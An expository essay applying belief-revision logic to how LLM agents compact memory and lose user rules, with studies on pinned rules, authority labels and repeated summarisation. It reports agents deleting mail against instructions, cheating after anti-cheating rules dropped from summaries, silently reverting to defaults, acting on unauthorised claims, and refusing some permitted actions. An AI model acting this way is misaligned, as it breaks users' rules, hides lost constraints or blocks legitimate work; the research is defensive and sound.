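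There may be no sensible way to say whether a fact or a rule is held more firmly, because evidence overturns facts but only someone with authority can lift a rule. A designer could rank facts by evidence and rules by authority, without comparing the two lists. The designer would then have to drop one of the first three conditions, because together they imply that any two commitments can be compared.

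Lindström and Rabinowicz developed a version of belief revision theory for partial rankings, in which some beliefs are not ranked against each other. The same new information can then lead to several equally reasonable sets of beliefs. When an agent can't rank a user's rule against a task note, it can ask her which to keep, which is better than choosing by an arbitrary number.

### Rott's criticism of minimal change

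Textbook accounts of belief revision often rest on two maxims: change as little as possible, and give up the least entrenched beliefs first. Rott argues in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that the standard theory follows neither.

Rott's first argument concerns revision. Suppose an agent believes t and r, then learns ¬t, that this is the real inbox. It could move to {¬t, r} or keep only ¬t. Once all consequences count, neither set of changes contains the other, although the first option looks like the smaller change. The first option adds "this is the real inbox and deletions need approval", which the second doesn't add. The second loses t∨r, which the first keeps. Rott proves that the same is true of any two different candidates, provided that each is consistent, contains the new information and includes all its own consequences. By this measure, an agent that keeps only the new information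 has made a minimal change.

The second argument is a case in which the agent drops the firmer of two beliefs. In inbox terms, the ranking is:

- test inbox, approval needed: 0
- test inbox, no approval needed: 1
- real inbox, approval needed: 2
- real inbox, no approval needed: 3

The rule r, "deletions need approval", has firmness 1. The sentence r→t, "if deletions need approval, this is the test inbox", has firmness 2. Together they imply t, so the agent can't keep both when it learns that this is the real inbox. It moves to the most plausible assignment that fits, "real inbox, approval needed", which keeps r and drops r→t, although r→t was firmer. This is sensible because the agent believed r→t only as a consequence of t. An auditor therefore can't prove a fault just by finding that a memory system lost a firmer sentence and kept a weaker one.

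Rott considers four replies:

- **Look at contraction instead.** Contraction only removes beliefs, so one result can clearly keep more than another. Rott answers that the comparison breaks down once the agent adds the new information, because the set that kept more also gains more new beliefs.
- **The theorems supply a measure.** Every change that fits the postulates amounts to choosing the closest possibilities under some ranking. Rott answers that a ranking built to prove a theorem need not measure closeness in any ordinary sense.
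- **Count changes to the ranking as well as to the beliefs.** One can define a smallest change this way, but the agent then holds each new belief so weakly that it is among the first to go in the next conflict.
- **Count only true beliefs.** An agent that loses as few truths as possible has to end up with an opinion on every question, including those on which it had none.

The reply about contraction is stronger for agent memory than for the closed sets that Rott discusses. A compactor that only deletes lines from a list adds no new beliefs, so a result that keeps {t, r} has clearly lost less than one that keeps {r}. But neither result has clearly lost less when one keeps {t} and the other keeps {r}, which is the usual situation under a length limit. The designer then needs a ranking and has to defend it on other grounds, such as harm. Rott takes no position on whether people ought to be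 conservative about their beliefs, but he claims that conservatism doesn't explain the theory.

### Checking a summariser's judgement of importance

When a language model decides what to keep, it uses its own estimate of importance instead of the ranking. *What to Keep, What to Forget* treats such estimates as a proxy for the damage that losing an item would do, and notes that agent summaries almost entirely lack a calibrated rule for when to stop compressing. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a pruning program rates importance in its current context, and that a deleted item can't be reassessed after the context changes.

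This process doesn't enforce the five conditions. A model that scores lines one at a time may rate "ask before deleting" higher than "no deletions without approval", although dominance requires that sentences that imply each other be equally firm. Structured storage doesn't solve this. Park acknowledges that Kumiho may store the same belief as different entries, depending on how the agent words it.

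To check a summariser, a tester first needs a question that measures entrenchment and not just prominence. Rott's definition provides one. A belief is firmer than another if the agent keeps the first and gives up the second on learning that they are not both true. So the tester shows the model two lines from its notes, tells it that at least one is wrong, and asks which it would still rely on. If it gives up both, they are equally firm. Several patterns of answers reveal a fault:

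- The model keeps one of two paraphrases.
- It keeps a general rule and gives up an instance of it.
- It prefers the first line to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.
- It gives up t when choosing between t and r, but gives up r on learning that the merged note "t and r" is wrong.

Twenty lines make 190 pairs, and a program can check all 1,140 groups of three for inconsistent answers. The tester should ask each question several times and in both orders, because a model's answers vary. The tester can also compare the answers with what the summariser does. If the model holds t∨r more firmly than t, r should remain in the new summary it writes after being told that t is wrong.

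A model can pass all these checks and still have a dangerous ranking. The test-only ranking meets all five conditions, and so would a ranking that put every task note above every safety rule. The tester therefore also needs pairs for which the correct order is known, such as the approval rule and the note about promotional mail, and has to get that order from the user or the designer.

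## Making some commitments unremovable

A ranking can put a user's rule above all of an agent's other beliefs, but in the standard theory it can't make the rule permanent. The success postulate makes every sentence removable unless it is a logical truth, and the maximality postulate reserves the top of the ranking for logical truths.

*Weak-Ensconcement for Shielded Base Contraction* (Mercado, Grimaldi and Rodriguez, 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot called Asimov. It believes that it must not injure humans and that Alex is human, so it also believes that it must not hurt Alex. A user then tells it to attack Alex. If the robot treats this as a request to give up "I must not hurt Alex", it has to drop one of its two premises. It should always keep the first, and the second is plainly true.

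In *Shielded base contraction*, Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2018) point out in the theory's defence that it applies only after an agent has decided to give something up. A designer who wants a rule to last therefore has to make that decision explicit.

### Screened revision and shielded contraction

In screened revision, which Makinson proposed in 1997, an agent has a set of core beliefs and checks new information against them. If the information is consistent with the core, the agent revises its other beliefs and keeps the core. Otherwise it ignores the information. Let r again mean "the rule that deletions need approval is in force", and suppose r is in the core. The agent accepts "this is the real inbox" and keeps r. It rejects "the approval rule is no longer in force", even when the user says so.

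The core should contain r but not d→c. If it also contained d→c and the mail server's log showed an unconfirmed deletion, the agent would have to reject the log, so it would never report its own breach.

Fermé and Hansson (2001), in *Shielded Contraction*, applied a similar idea to giving up beliefs. The designer chooses a set R of retractable sentences, and the agent contracts only by those:

K∼p = K÷p if p is in R, and K∼p = K otherwise.

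Garapa and colleagues list three conditions that the designer's choice of R must meet. The conditions are easier to follow when stated for the protected sentences, which are the ones outside R.

| Condition | What it requires | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive completeness | If p and q are protected, so is p∧q | Someone asks the agent to give up "both rules are in force", and it has to drop one |
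| Non-retractability propagation | Everything that follows from a protected sentence is protected | The agent gives up "deleting Lena's mail needs approval", and the general rule goes with it |
| Non-retractability preservation | Protected sentences remain after every contraction | The agent gives up something else, and a protected rule disappears as a side effect |

The first two conditions mean that the protected set contains everything that follows from it. A designer can therefore write a short list of rules and protect all their consequences.

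The third condition is easy to overlook. In the test-only ranking from the previous section, the agent lost r when it gave up t, "this is the test inbox". Refusing every request to give up r would not have prevented this, because nobody made one.

Fermé and Hansson obtained all three conditions by dropping maximality, one of the five conditions on entrenchment. Rules can then share the top of the ranking with logical truths, and the agent refuses to give up anything ranked there. If r is at the top, so is t∨r, because r implies t∨r and dominance prevents t∨r from ranking below r. When the agent gives up a less firm belief t, it keeps r, since t is less firm than t∨r. In terms of ranked possibilities, the designer rules out every assignment in which r is false. The agent can then stop believing t only by adding the possibility "real inbox, approval needed".

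According to Garapa and colleagues, shielded contractions of this kind satisfy every AGM postulate except success, which two weaker postulates replace. Relative success requires that an agent asked to give up a belief either gives it up or changes nothing. Persistence requires that if the agent keeps a belief when asked to give it up, it also keeps that belief when giving up anything else. An agent that changes nothing should tell the user, who may otherwise think it has carried out her request.

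### Protecting a conclusion without its premises

Protection can spread to sentences that the designer never meant to protect. Suppose an agent's list has two lines:

- s: this mailbox is shared.
- s→r: if this mailbox is shared, the approval rule is in force.

The designer protects r, which isn't on the list but follows from the two lines. The agent then learns that the mailbox belongs to one person and tries to give up s. Preservation blocks the change because the list would no longer imply r without s. It blocks giving up s→r for the same reason, so protecting the conclusion has made both premises permanent. The agent goes on believing that a private mailbox is shared, which might lead it to show the mail to colleagues.

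| Stored lines | Can the agent give up s? | Can it give up s→r? |
|---|---|---|
| s, s→r | No, because r would be lost | No, because r would be lost |
| s, s→r, r | Yes, because r has its own line | No, because r implies it |

If the agent stores r on its own line, it can correct its mistake about the mailbox. It still can't give up s→r, but this is harmless because r already implies s→r.

Whether r should have its own line depends on what the user said. If she asked for approval only in shared mailboxes, the designer should have protected the conditional s→r and let r lapse when s turned out to be false. Protecting the user's sentence avoids both errors. The robot Asimov has a similar problem if its designer protects only "I must not hurt Alex", because it could never learn that Alex is a mannequin.

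The blocking happens because the agent works with a list. A belief set contains r itself as well as the premises, so an agent could give up s and keep r. Garapa and colleagues studied shielded contraction on lists because real systems store lists. One application they give is databases, where a programmer may specify constraints that no update can remove.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

A summariser can omit a rule without any request to remove it, so a safeguard that blocks removal requests can't prevent the omission. Practical systems therefore store protected rules separately and add them back after each compaction.

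Wang and colleagues built an extractor that reads only the user's messages. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each one for side constraints and adds any it finds to a register. The ordinary compactor still summarises the history, and the software appends the register to the summary. The table gives percentages averaged over the compactors.

| | Agent transcripts | Research tasks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
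| Rules kept by the summary | 11.6 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Rules kept by the register | 93.7 | 95.1 | 90.3 |
| Compliance with the summary alone | 54.4 | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Compliance with the register added | 96.2 | 96.3 | 93.4 |
| Compliance with the rule placed just before the request | 98.4 | 96.0 | 94.4 |

The extractor needs no training, and it took at most about 13 seconds to read the user's side of a 100,000-token history. It works well because its task is much narrower than a summariser's. It looks for one kind of sentence in a small part of the text, and the register doesn't share space with the state of the task.

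It also assumes that rules come from the user and that the model can recognise each one in a single message. A company policy the agent read in a file would not enter the register. "Same for archiving" might also be left out, because it makes sense only after the message before it. The model could also register somebody else's instructions as rules when the user has pasted them in only to ask for comments.

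Chen's method, Constraint Pinning, keeps the rules in a buffer that the summariser never rewrites. After each compaction, the software reinserts them word for word and checks that the new context still implies them. In the main experiment, with seven models, violations fell from 30 per cent to 0. A larger run with five of the models also had no violations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4 per cent. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than half a per cent of a 10,000-token history.

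An agent can avoid every violation by refusing everything, so Chen also tested seven permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something under the spending limit. Agents with pinned rules completed these actions 99 per cent of the time. Agents with the rule in an uncompacted history completed them 90 per cent of the time and refused the rest, so a rule restated close to the request may be easier to apply precisely.

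Chen states that a rule can be pinned only if someone can quote it. Pinning protects only the rule's text, while shielded contraction also protects its consequences. Definitions that the rule depends on, such as which files count as confidential, must be pinned too.

### SafeContext and a full budget

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, tested a third system, SafeContext, with much weaker results. It labels each incoming piece of text as policy or data, reserves part of the token budget for policy, and compresses only the data. When space is tight, it can also repeat short reminders near the user's latest request.

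The test used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and limited their context to 260 tokens, so that there was too little room for both rules and data. When the software cut off old text, the models followed every applicable rule in 2.7 per cent of cases. SafeContext with reminders raised this to 6.1 per cent. Compared with a good structured summary, SafeContext lowered full compliance by 0.1 percentage points with reminders and 1.2 without, and both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

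Chen's and Santos-Grueiro's results are consistent. In Chen's main experiment, the models always obeyed a rule they could see, so restoring the rule solved the problem. The small models often broke visible rules, so protecting the text helped less. The benefit of pinning therefore depends on how reliably the model follows rules it can see, and a designer can estimate that benefit in advance by measuring compliance without compaction.

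A later version of Santos-Grueiro's paper covers the case where the protected rules themselves don't fit. In 25 of 48 test cases, ordinary pinning left out some rules and called the model anyway. When the software checked the fit first, it stopped in those 25 cases instead. A design that stored each rule with its source, scope and conditions was no safer. It stopped more often, in 27 or 31 cases depending on the format, because the formatting used up room.

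Within a single job, the list will usually stay short. The coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied had about six live constraints each, which would take roughly 300 tokens at the length of Chen's pinned text. Chen also found no violations when the relevant rule was among 15 irrelevant ones. But an assistant that collects rules for years could accumulate several hundred, and nobody has shown that a model will still find the right one among that many. The assistant could pin only the rules that apply to the current task, but it would then depend on a selection step to choose the right ones.

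### Rules that are unstated, out of date or in conflict

Users never state some commitments outright. Suppose a user has rejected three proposals to delete mail from her family. She evidently wants the agent to leave that mail alone, but she hasn't said so in words the agent can quote. If the agent writes its own rule and pins it, it makes a guess permanent. It is safer for the agent to ask, "Should I leave all family mail alone?", because the extractor can then record her answer.

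A protected rule can also stay in force after it is no longer needed. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) describes an extreme case, a logic called RCie in which an agent that accepts a sentence "boldly" can never give it up. An agent's register needs a way to remove rules, because many of a user's rules are temporary, like the one about the Travel folder.

Wang and colleagues define the register as the constraints extracted from every user message so far, so a rule the user has lifted stays there unless something removes it. Their test could not reveal this problem because every planted rule was still in force when they checked it. Related evidence suggests the problem is serious. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of memories that only add entries. Once earlier facts had reversed, agents with such a memory did worse than agents with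 no memory. Revoking the contradicted entries preserved accuracy.

The simplest remedy is to protect the rule together with its end condition. For example, "Until 30 June, ask before deleting" can stay in the register permanently because it stops applying after that date. If an event ends the rule, the software has to detect the event and mark the entry as closed.

Two protected rules can also conflict. Suppose a user says "never delete anything without my approval" and "delete any message containing a password immediately". These rules conflict only when a message containing a password arrives and the user hasn't approved its deletion. If the designer has protected both rules as plain statements about what the agent does, the agent can't drop either one, so it must reject the facts that contradict them. If the protected statements are themselves inconsistent, every sentence follows from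 them, so by propagation every sentence is protected and the agent can never give up anything.

Protecting the statement "this rule is in force" for each rule avoids the contradiction, since two rules can both be in force even when nobody can obey both. This doesn't tell the agent what to do. In this case, the agent can move the message somewhere safe and ask, which breaks the second rule but can be undone.

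### Source labels and authority collapse

A register that protects whatever looks like a rule will protect the wrong things unless it records who said them. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how this information is lost when a model turns a history into stored memories. They call the loss "authority collapse". For example, a third-party report that the user lives in Seattle becomes "The user lives in Seattle", and the agent later updates her profile as though she had told it to. Even if the report is true, it doesn't authorize the agent to make that change.

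Zhan and colleagues wrote 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but it came from the user in one and from a source that could not authorise the later action in the other. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems, with each of seven models. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. It did not occur in the remaining one only because that combination kept none of the 350 unauthorised claims.

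On average, the models omitted 74 per cent of the unauthorised claims, kept 18 per cent in a form that implied too much authority, and kept 8 per cent with their limits intact. Forcing the models to keep the claims raised the share that implied too much authority to 56 per cent. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement lowered that share to 10 per cent.

They then gave agents the stored claims and a task that required one of them. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent took the action when the source didn't permit it and when the source did.

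| What the agent received | Not permitted | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| The claim, with its source described in words | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| The claim, with a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| The claim, with the label of the least trusted source in the history | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| The claim, with its correct label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| The claim, with its source in words and its correct label | 2.7 | 53.9 |

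With the claim alone, the agents acted equally often whether or not they had permission. Warnings and blanket distrust made them act less often in both cases but didn't help them tell the two apart. Only the correct label stopped most of the forbidden actions without reducing the permitted ones.

Software can assign these labels with little help from a model. In the full pipeline, a model picked the message that best supported each memory, and a fixed rule turned the sender's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while completed permitted actions went from 139 to 140. Few permitted actions were completed partly because the memory writer had omitted 94 of the 350 permitted claims, which labels can't restore.

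Labels have to survive later summaries too. Shah and Kathrotia warn that if a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one web page makes the whole summary untrusted, and the fourth row of the table shows how little an agent can do then. To avoid this, they suggest summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately, or labelling each claim.

### Who may lift a protected rule

A protected rule needs an owner who can lift it, normally the user who gave it or someone with authority over her. Logic can express part of this. Let r be the approval rule and let l mean "the user has lifted the approval rule". The designer protects l∨r instead of r, which means the rule is in force unless the user has lifted it. As long as the agent believes ¬l, r follows. Once the user lifts the rule, the agent stops believing ¬l, and r no longer follows.

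Protecting l∨r alone is not quite enough. Suppose a colleague writes that deletions no longer need approval (¬r), and the agent believes him. The agent then infers l, that the user has lifted the rule, from ¬r and l∨r. The software therefore has to protect ¬l as well, and change it only when the user herself lifts the rule. Until then, r is also protected because it follows from l∨r and ¬l.

The model can't reliably tell whether a change to a pinned rule is authorized by reading the conversation, because everything there arrives as text. Chen concludes that such changes need a trusted channel outside the conversation, such as a settings page that only the user can open. This is less convenient for the user, who can no longer lift a rule by mentioning it in passing. A reasonable compromise is to let her add rules in the chat but require her to confirm their removal through the trusted channel.

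Lifting one rule should not affect the others. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system that tracks which permissions depend on which part of an instruction. When the user changes one part, the system revokes only the permissions that relied on it. In tests with three models and two tasks, this made the agents' actions safer and raised their success rate.

### Rules that survive and are still broken

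Wang and colleagues' inbox agent sometimes deleted mail even after the user had repeated her instruction. In Chen's main experiment, agents never broke a pinned rule, although they sometimes did in a harder test with deceptive messages. The number of steps probably matters. Agents in Chen's main experiment made a single decision right after compaction, while the inbox agent worked through many steps and could go wrong at each one. The lack of violations in Chen's main experiment is therefore weaker evidence about how agents would behave in a job with hundreds of decisions.

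If a program can check a rule, the tool should enforce it. A delete command that fails without a recorded approval would have protected Yue's inbox whether or not the agent remembered her instruction. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of developers' instruction files for agents, in which 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules had no matching control in the software. They also note that an agent can use one approval several times if it retries or restarts a task, so the software has to keep a count of uses where compaction can't alter it.

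This doesn't work for many rules. A program can check that the user approved a list of messages, but it can't check whether the agent followed an instruction to "leave anything important alone". For such rules, the agent's judgement is the only safeguard, and pinning at least ensures that the agent has the user's words to judge by.

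## Compressing the same history many times

A job that runs for days goes through many compactions, and most agents build each new summary from the previous one plus whatever has happened since. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) lists six coding agents that work this way, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The original conversation may still be on disk, but the summariser doesn't read it again.

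A loss in one summary therefore carries over into all later ones. In the notation of the future-behaviour test, if C(h₁) = C(h₂), then C(C(h₁)z) = C(C(h₂)z) for any later events z, apart from chance variation in the model's wording. If only one of the histories contained a rule, later summaries can't show which one. The agent can recover the rule only from outside the summary, for example if the user repeats it.

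### Losses over successive rounds

In the ProgramBench runs of Salle and colleagues, the opening prompt stated three rules against cheating, and nothing repeated them later. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, the fifteenth 2.41 and the thirtieth 2.65. These figures are probably slightly too low, because when the model judging the summaries disagreed with a human checker, it had usually counted a missing rule as present.

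Ordinary scores didn't reveal the problem, because they stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, on a scale from 0 to 1, however often a run compacted its history. When Salle and colleagues gave zero to every run that broke a rule, scores fell from 0.03 below average without compaction to 0.28 below with 32 or more compactions. This doesn't prove that the missing rules caused the fall, because there were few violations and longer runs also offer more chances to cheat.

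In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 project constraints in an 88-turn conversation, stating each once. They chose unusual constraints, such as a limit of seven retries where the default is three. They then summarised the conversation, added more work, and summarised again. The table shows average percentages over five runs.

| Rounds | Total compression | Kept | Partly kept | Lost |
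|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 17-fold | 62 | 1 | 37 |
| 3 | 31-fold | 46 | 1 | 53 |

A one-round test would have shown no constraint completely lost. But total compression also rose with each round, and there was no comparison with a 31-fold compaction done in one step, so repetition may not explain the whole loss.

Zahn and Chana tested the loss of facts in only one compaction. Claude answered 8 of 20 questions correctly from the summary and replied to the other 12 that it lacked the information. Agents that had lost a constraint did not report the loss and went back to the default.

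Chen found that violations rose from 0 to 78 per cent over four rounds of compaction. In his main experiment, agents broke rules missing from their summaries in only 38 per cent of episodes. If the repeated test used the same tasks and models, losing the rule from every summary would explain a violation rate of only about 38 per cent. The repeated test may have used harder cases, or the summaries may have made the forbidden action more likely. After one compaction, DeepSeek broke rules in 59 per cent of episodes, compared with 37 per cent when Chen had never stated them. He suggests that a summary can make the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule against it.

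### Ten rounds at the first round's rate

If the first summary lacks 0.92 of three rules, each rule has about a 31 per cent chance of disappearing and a 69 per cent chance of surviving. Suppose every rule faces the same risk in every round and never comes back. The average number missing after n rounds is then

3 × (1 − 0.693ⁿ)

which is 2.92 after ten rounds, well above the measured 1.93. Whether the rules disappear together or separately makes no difference to this average. The likelier mistake is to assume one level of risk for every run.

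Differences between summarisers can produce a gap of this size. For example, 40 per cent of runs might have a reliable summariser, with a 1 per cent chance of losing each rule in each round, while the other 60 per cent have an unreliable one, with a 50 per cent chance.

| Compactions | Missing, if all runs are alike | Missing, with two kinds of run | Missing, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
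| 10 | 2.92 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| 15 | 2.99 | 1.97 | 2.41 |
| 30 | 3.00 | 2.11 | 2.65 |

The careless summarisers lose nearly everything within a few rounds, and the average loss then rises slowly because the careful ones lose so little. I chose the invented percentages to fit the measured losses at the first and tenth compactions. After the tenth, the measured losses rise much faster than the mixture predicts.

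One reason is that the later averages cover different runs. With compaction at 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted its history 27.7 times per run on average, GPT-5.4 15.1 times and Claude Opus 4.6 4.9 times. GPT-5.3-Codex also lost the most rules and Claude Opus 4.6 the fewest. So the average for the thirtieth compaction comes from few runs, mostly by models that lose many rules.

The changing mix of models probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If each model's first summary had been missing as many rules as its average summary, then with equal numbers of runs per model, the average after the first compaction would have been 1.67 missing rules, not 0.92. So some models very likely lost more rules as their runs went on, but the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 doesn't describe a typical run.

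Zahn and Chana's results, by contrast, show more loss than a constant risk per round would produce. If each round had kept 91 per cent, 75 per cent would have remained after three, but only 46 per cent did. The loss from one compaction is therefore a poor predictor of the loss from several.

### What repetition does in the theory

Variable forgetting doesn't compound in this way. By Delgrande's properties, forgetting the same words twice removes nothing more than forgetting them once, and the order in which an agent forgets several words makes no difference. Contracting by the same sentence twice also removes nothing more, because the agent no longer believes the sentence after the first contraction, and vacuity requires that contracting by a sentence the agent doesn't believe change nothing.

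A compactor that keeps losing more about a fixed subject is removing something new each time, perhaps the ban on internet access in one round and the ban on copying in the next. It is therefore not forgetting that subject in Delgrande's sense. New events can justify removing a rule that has lapsed, but the ProgramBench rules applied until the end of the run.

Marginalisation, the version of forgetting for ranked possibilities that Becker and colleagues studied, also gives the same result whether done in one step or several, because taking the lowest rank in each group and then the lowest of those gives the lowest rank overall. It leaves the agent with a ranking to use next time, which the original theory of contraction doesn't provide.

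### Why a belief set is not enough

AGM contraction uses a ranking to choose what to give up, but returns only a set of beliefs. The agent then has no ranking for its next contraction. Suppose it has one rule requiring approval for deletions and another requiring approval for archiving, and it believes that this is the test inbox. It ranks the possibilities as follows, with 0 the most plausible:

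| Rules in force | Test inbox | Real inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 1 |
| Deletion rule only | 2 | 3 |
| Archiving rule only | 4 | 5 |
| Neither | 6 | 7 |

The agent gives up the belief "this is the test inbox". It now considers both possibilities in the top row equally plausible, so it still believes that both rules are in force. The eight AGM postulates don't determine the order of the other six possibilities.

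The user then says one of the two rules no longer applies, without saying which. With the old order, the agent would give up the archiving rule and keep the deletion rule. If the order changed during the first contraction, it might give up the deletion rule instead. In that case, the agent loses the rule it originally held more firmly, even though each contraction can satisfy all eight postulates.

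Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl addressed this problem for revision in 1997. They replaced the belief set with an epistemic state, which also contains the agent's strategy for changing its beliefs, as Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle explain in *A Conditional Perspective for Iterated Belief Contraction* (2019). *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) sets out Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates with the matching conditions on the ranking. In the table, the agent learns p and then q.

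| Postulate | Condition on the ranking when the agent learns p |
|---|---|
| If q implies p, the agent ends up with the same beliefs as if it had learned only q | Possibilities in which p is true keep their order |
| If q implies ¬p, the agent ends up with the same beliefs as if it had learned only q | Possibilities in which p is false keep their order |
| If learning only q would make the agent believe p, it believes p after learning both | If a possibility with p true is more plausible than one with p false, it stays so |
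| If learning only q would not make the agent reject p, it doesn't reject p after learning both | If a possibility with p true is at least as plausible as one with p false, it stays so |

The postulate for cases where q implies ¬p has an awkward consequence when a summary merges two facts. Suppose an agent with no opinion about two invoices reads, as one sentence, "invoices 101 and 102 have been paid". It then learns that 101 has not been paid, which contradicts the merged sentence. The postulate requires the agent to have the same beliefs as if it had never read that sentence, so the agent must also stop believing that 102 has been paid. If it had learned the two facts separately, the postulates would let it keep the belief about 102.

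Chopra, Ghose, Meyer and Wong extended the AGM postulates for contraction to epistemic states. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez later stated conditions for repeated contraction that don't depend on a revision operator. When an agent gives up p, the possibilities in which p is true must keep their order of plausibility, and so must those in which p is false. A possibility in which p is false may become more plausible relative to one in which p is true, but not less.

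These conditions protect the deletion rule in the example. "Deletion rule only" is more plausible than "archiving rule only" in both the test inbox and the real inbox, and giving up "this is the test inbox" can't change either order. So when the agent later has to give up one of the rules, the most plausible choice is to give up the archiving rule, however the two columns move relative to each other. The conditions also preserve a bad ranking, so an agent that held the archiving rule more firmly would lose the deletion rule.

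A belief can also weaken before it disappears. *Decrement Operators in Belief Change* (Sauerwald and Beierle, 2019) studies contraction, the removal of a belief, when it takes several steps. During those steps, the agent's plausibility ranking can change while it still holds the belief. Repeated paraphrasing may weaken a commitment in a similar way. "Never delete without approval" could become "check before deleting", then "be careful with deletions", and then be dropped. A check only for whether the summary mentions deletions would miss this weakening until the last step.

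### What each summary has to carry forward

Each compaction therefore has to pass on the agent's beliefs, their ranking, and the list of protected rules, because the next compaction needs all three. A summary that contains only the beliefs is incomplete even if every sentence in it is true.

The ranking can use statements instead of numbers. Sauerwald and colleagues use statements of the form "belief β even in the absence of α", which are true when the agent would keep β after giving up α. For example, "Deletions need approval, even if this is not the test inbox" distinguishes a standing rule from one that applies only to tests. A summary could also say "if one approval rule has to go, give up the archiving rule first". Twenty yes-or-no statements allow 2²⁰ possibilities, about a million, so a summariser should write such lines only where the wrong choice would do harm.

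Software should copy the protected list unchanged at each compaction instead of asking a model to find the rules again. Suppose an extractor like the one Wang and colleagues built catches 95 per cent of a user's rules. If software copies those rules exactly, the same 95 per cent remain after ten compactions. If it instead extracts the rules from each new summary, with the same success rate each time, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, remain. The software also has to update the list as soon as a user lifts a rule, because the next summary may omit the message that lifted it.

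### Summarising the last summary or the original

An agent could avoid building on old mistakes by returning to the archived conversation each time it compacts its memory. The best evidence for this comes from agents that write lessons for themselves. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it could already solve without a memory. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 by the tenth round.

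Newer models had similar trouble when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without memory, peaked at 80 and fell to 68 after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 and fell back to 48, so its memory still helped. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. Losing a condition would be dangerous in a permission, such as one to delete freely in the test inbox. However, their experiments tested problem-solving, not whether a user's rules survive.

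*MINTEval* (2026) reports that an agent also did better on a set of reasoning puzzles when it read a long text in larger pieces and so updated its memory fewer times. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the raw record and rebuilding memory from it. Its author rebuilds memory whenever the memory format changes, but has no evidence that this works better than gradual rewriting.

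Cost is the main objection. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that using Claude Fable 5 to compress a history of 800,000 tokens into a summary of 100,000 would cost $13, and that writing the summary would take about 26 minutes. They assume the agent does this for every query. Doing it only at each compaction would be much cheaper. A summary of 3,000 tokens would cost about $8.15 and take under a minute to write, plus the time to read the history.

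But the history eventually outgrows the context window. If it grows by one windowful between compactions, rereading the original every time means reading 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 windowfuls over ten compactions, instead of 10. The agent can read less by summarising each windowful once, storing those summaries unchanged, and combining them when needed. The oldest text then goes through two rounds of summarising instead of ten, though the stored summaries will also need compressing if the job lasts long enough.

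Giving the agent access to the archive is not enough. Salle and colleagues tested saving the full history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. This didn't improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether it helped agents recover lost rules.

Summarising the original afresh each time doesn't guarantee that a rule is present either. Suppose each summary has a 69 per cent chance of keeping a given rule, independently of the others. The tenth summary has that same chance of containing it, compared with 2.6 per cent if each summary builds on the last. But the chance that all ten contain it is still only 2.6 per cent. The rule would probably be missing at some point during the job, and an agent like Yue's could empty the inbox then. The software therefore has to copy protected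 rules separately, even if it rebuilds everything else from the archive.

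## Testing a memory system against the postulates

Logicians wrote the contraction postulates for ideal operations on sentences, but a tester can turn each one into a check on a real summary. The tester starts with a history whose commitments are known because somebody planted or listed them beforehand. The tester then compacts the history, sometimes with a request to forget something, and compares the result with those commitments.

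### A test for each postulate

Every summary leaves things out, so a memory system would fail most of these tests if the tester applied them to every sentence of the history. The tests are useful when applied to the commitments that must survive.

| Postulate | What the tester compares | What counts as failure | When failure is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Each statement in the summary with the history | The history doesn't support the statement | The summary adds the reason for giving up a belief |
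| Success | The summary with the statement the agent was to forget | A reader can still infer the statement | The request came from someone without authority |
| Vacuity | Summaries written with and without a request to forget something the history never mentions | The request makes a commitment disappear | The commitment had already lapsed |
| Extensionality | Results for two wordings with the same meaning | One wording fares better | The wordings differ in meaning after all |
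| Relevance | Each missing line with the statement the agent gave up | The line did nothing to imply that statement | The length limit forced the loss, and the software reported it |
| Recovery | The original list with the list after removing a statement and adding it back | Something is still missing | A new source supports the statement, and the old source is still unreliable |
| Archive restoration | An entry's original text with its text after restoration | The entry differs, or restoring it undid a later change elsewhere | The user has replaced the entry in the meantime |

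Testing inclusion can take many trials, because summaries rarely contain inventions. Between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent of the summaries from Chu's two small models contained a permission that did not exist. A tester would need about 230 summaries at the higher rate, and about 3,000 at the lower, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such error.

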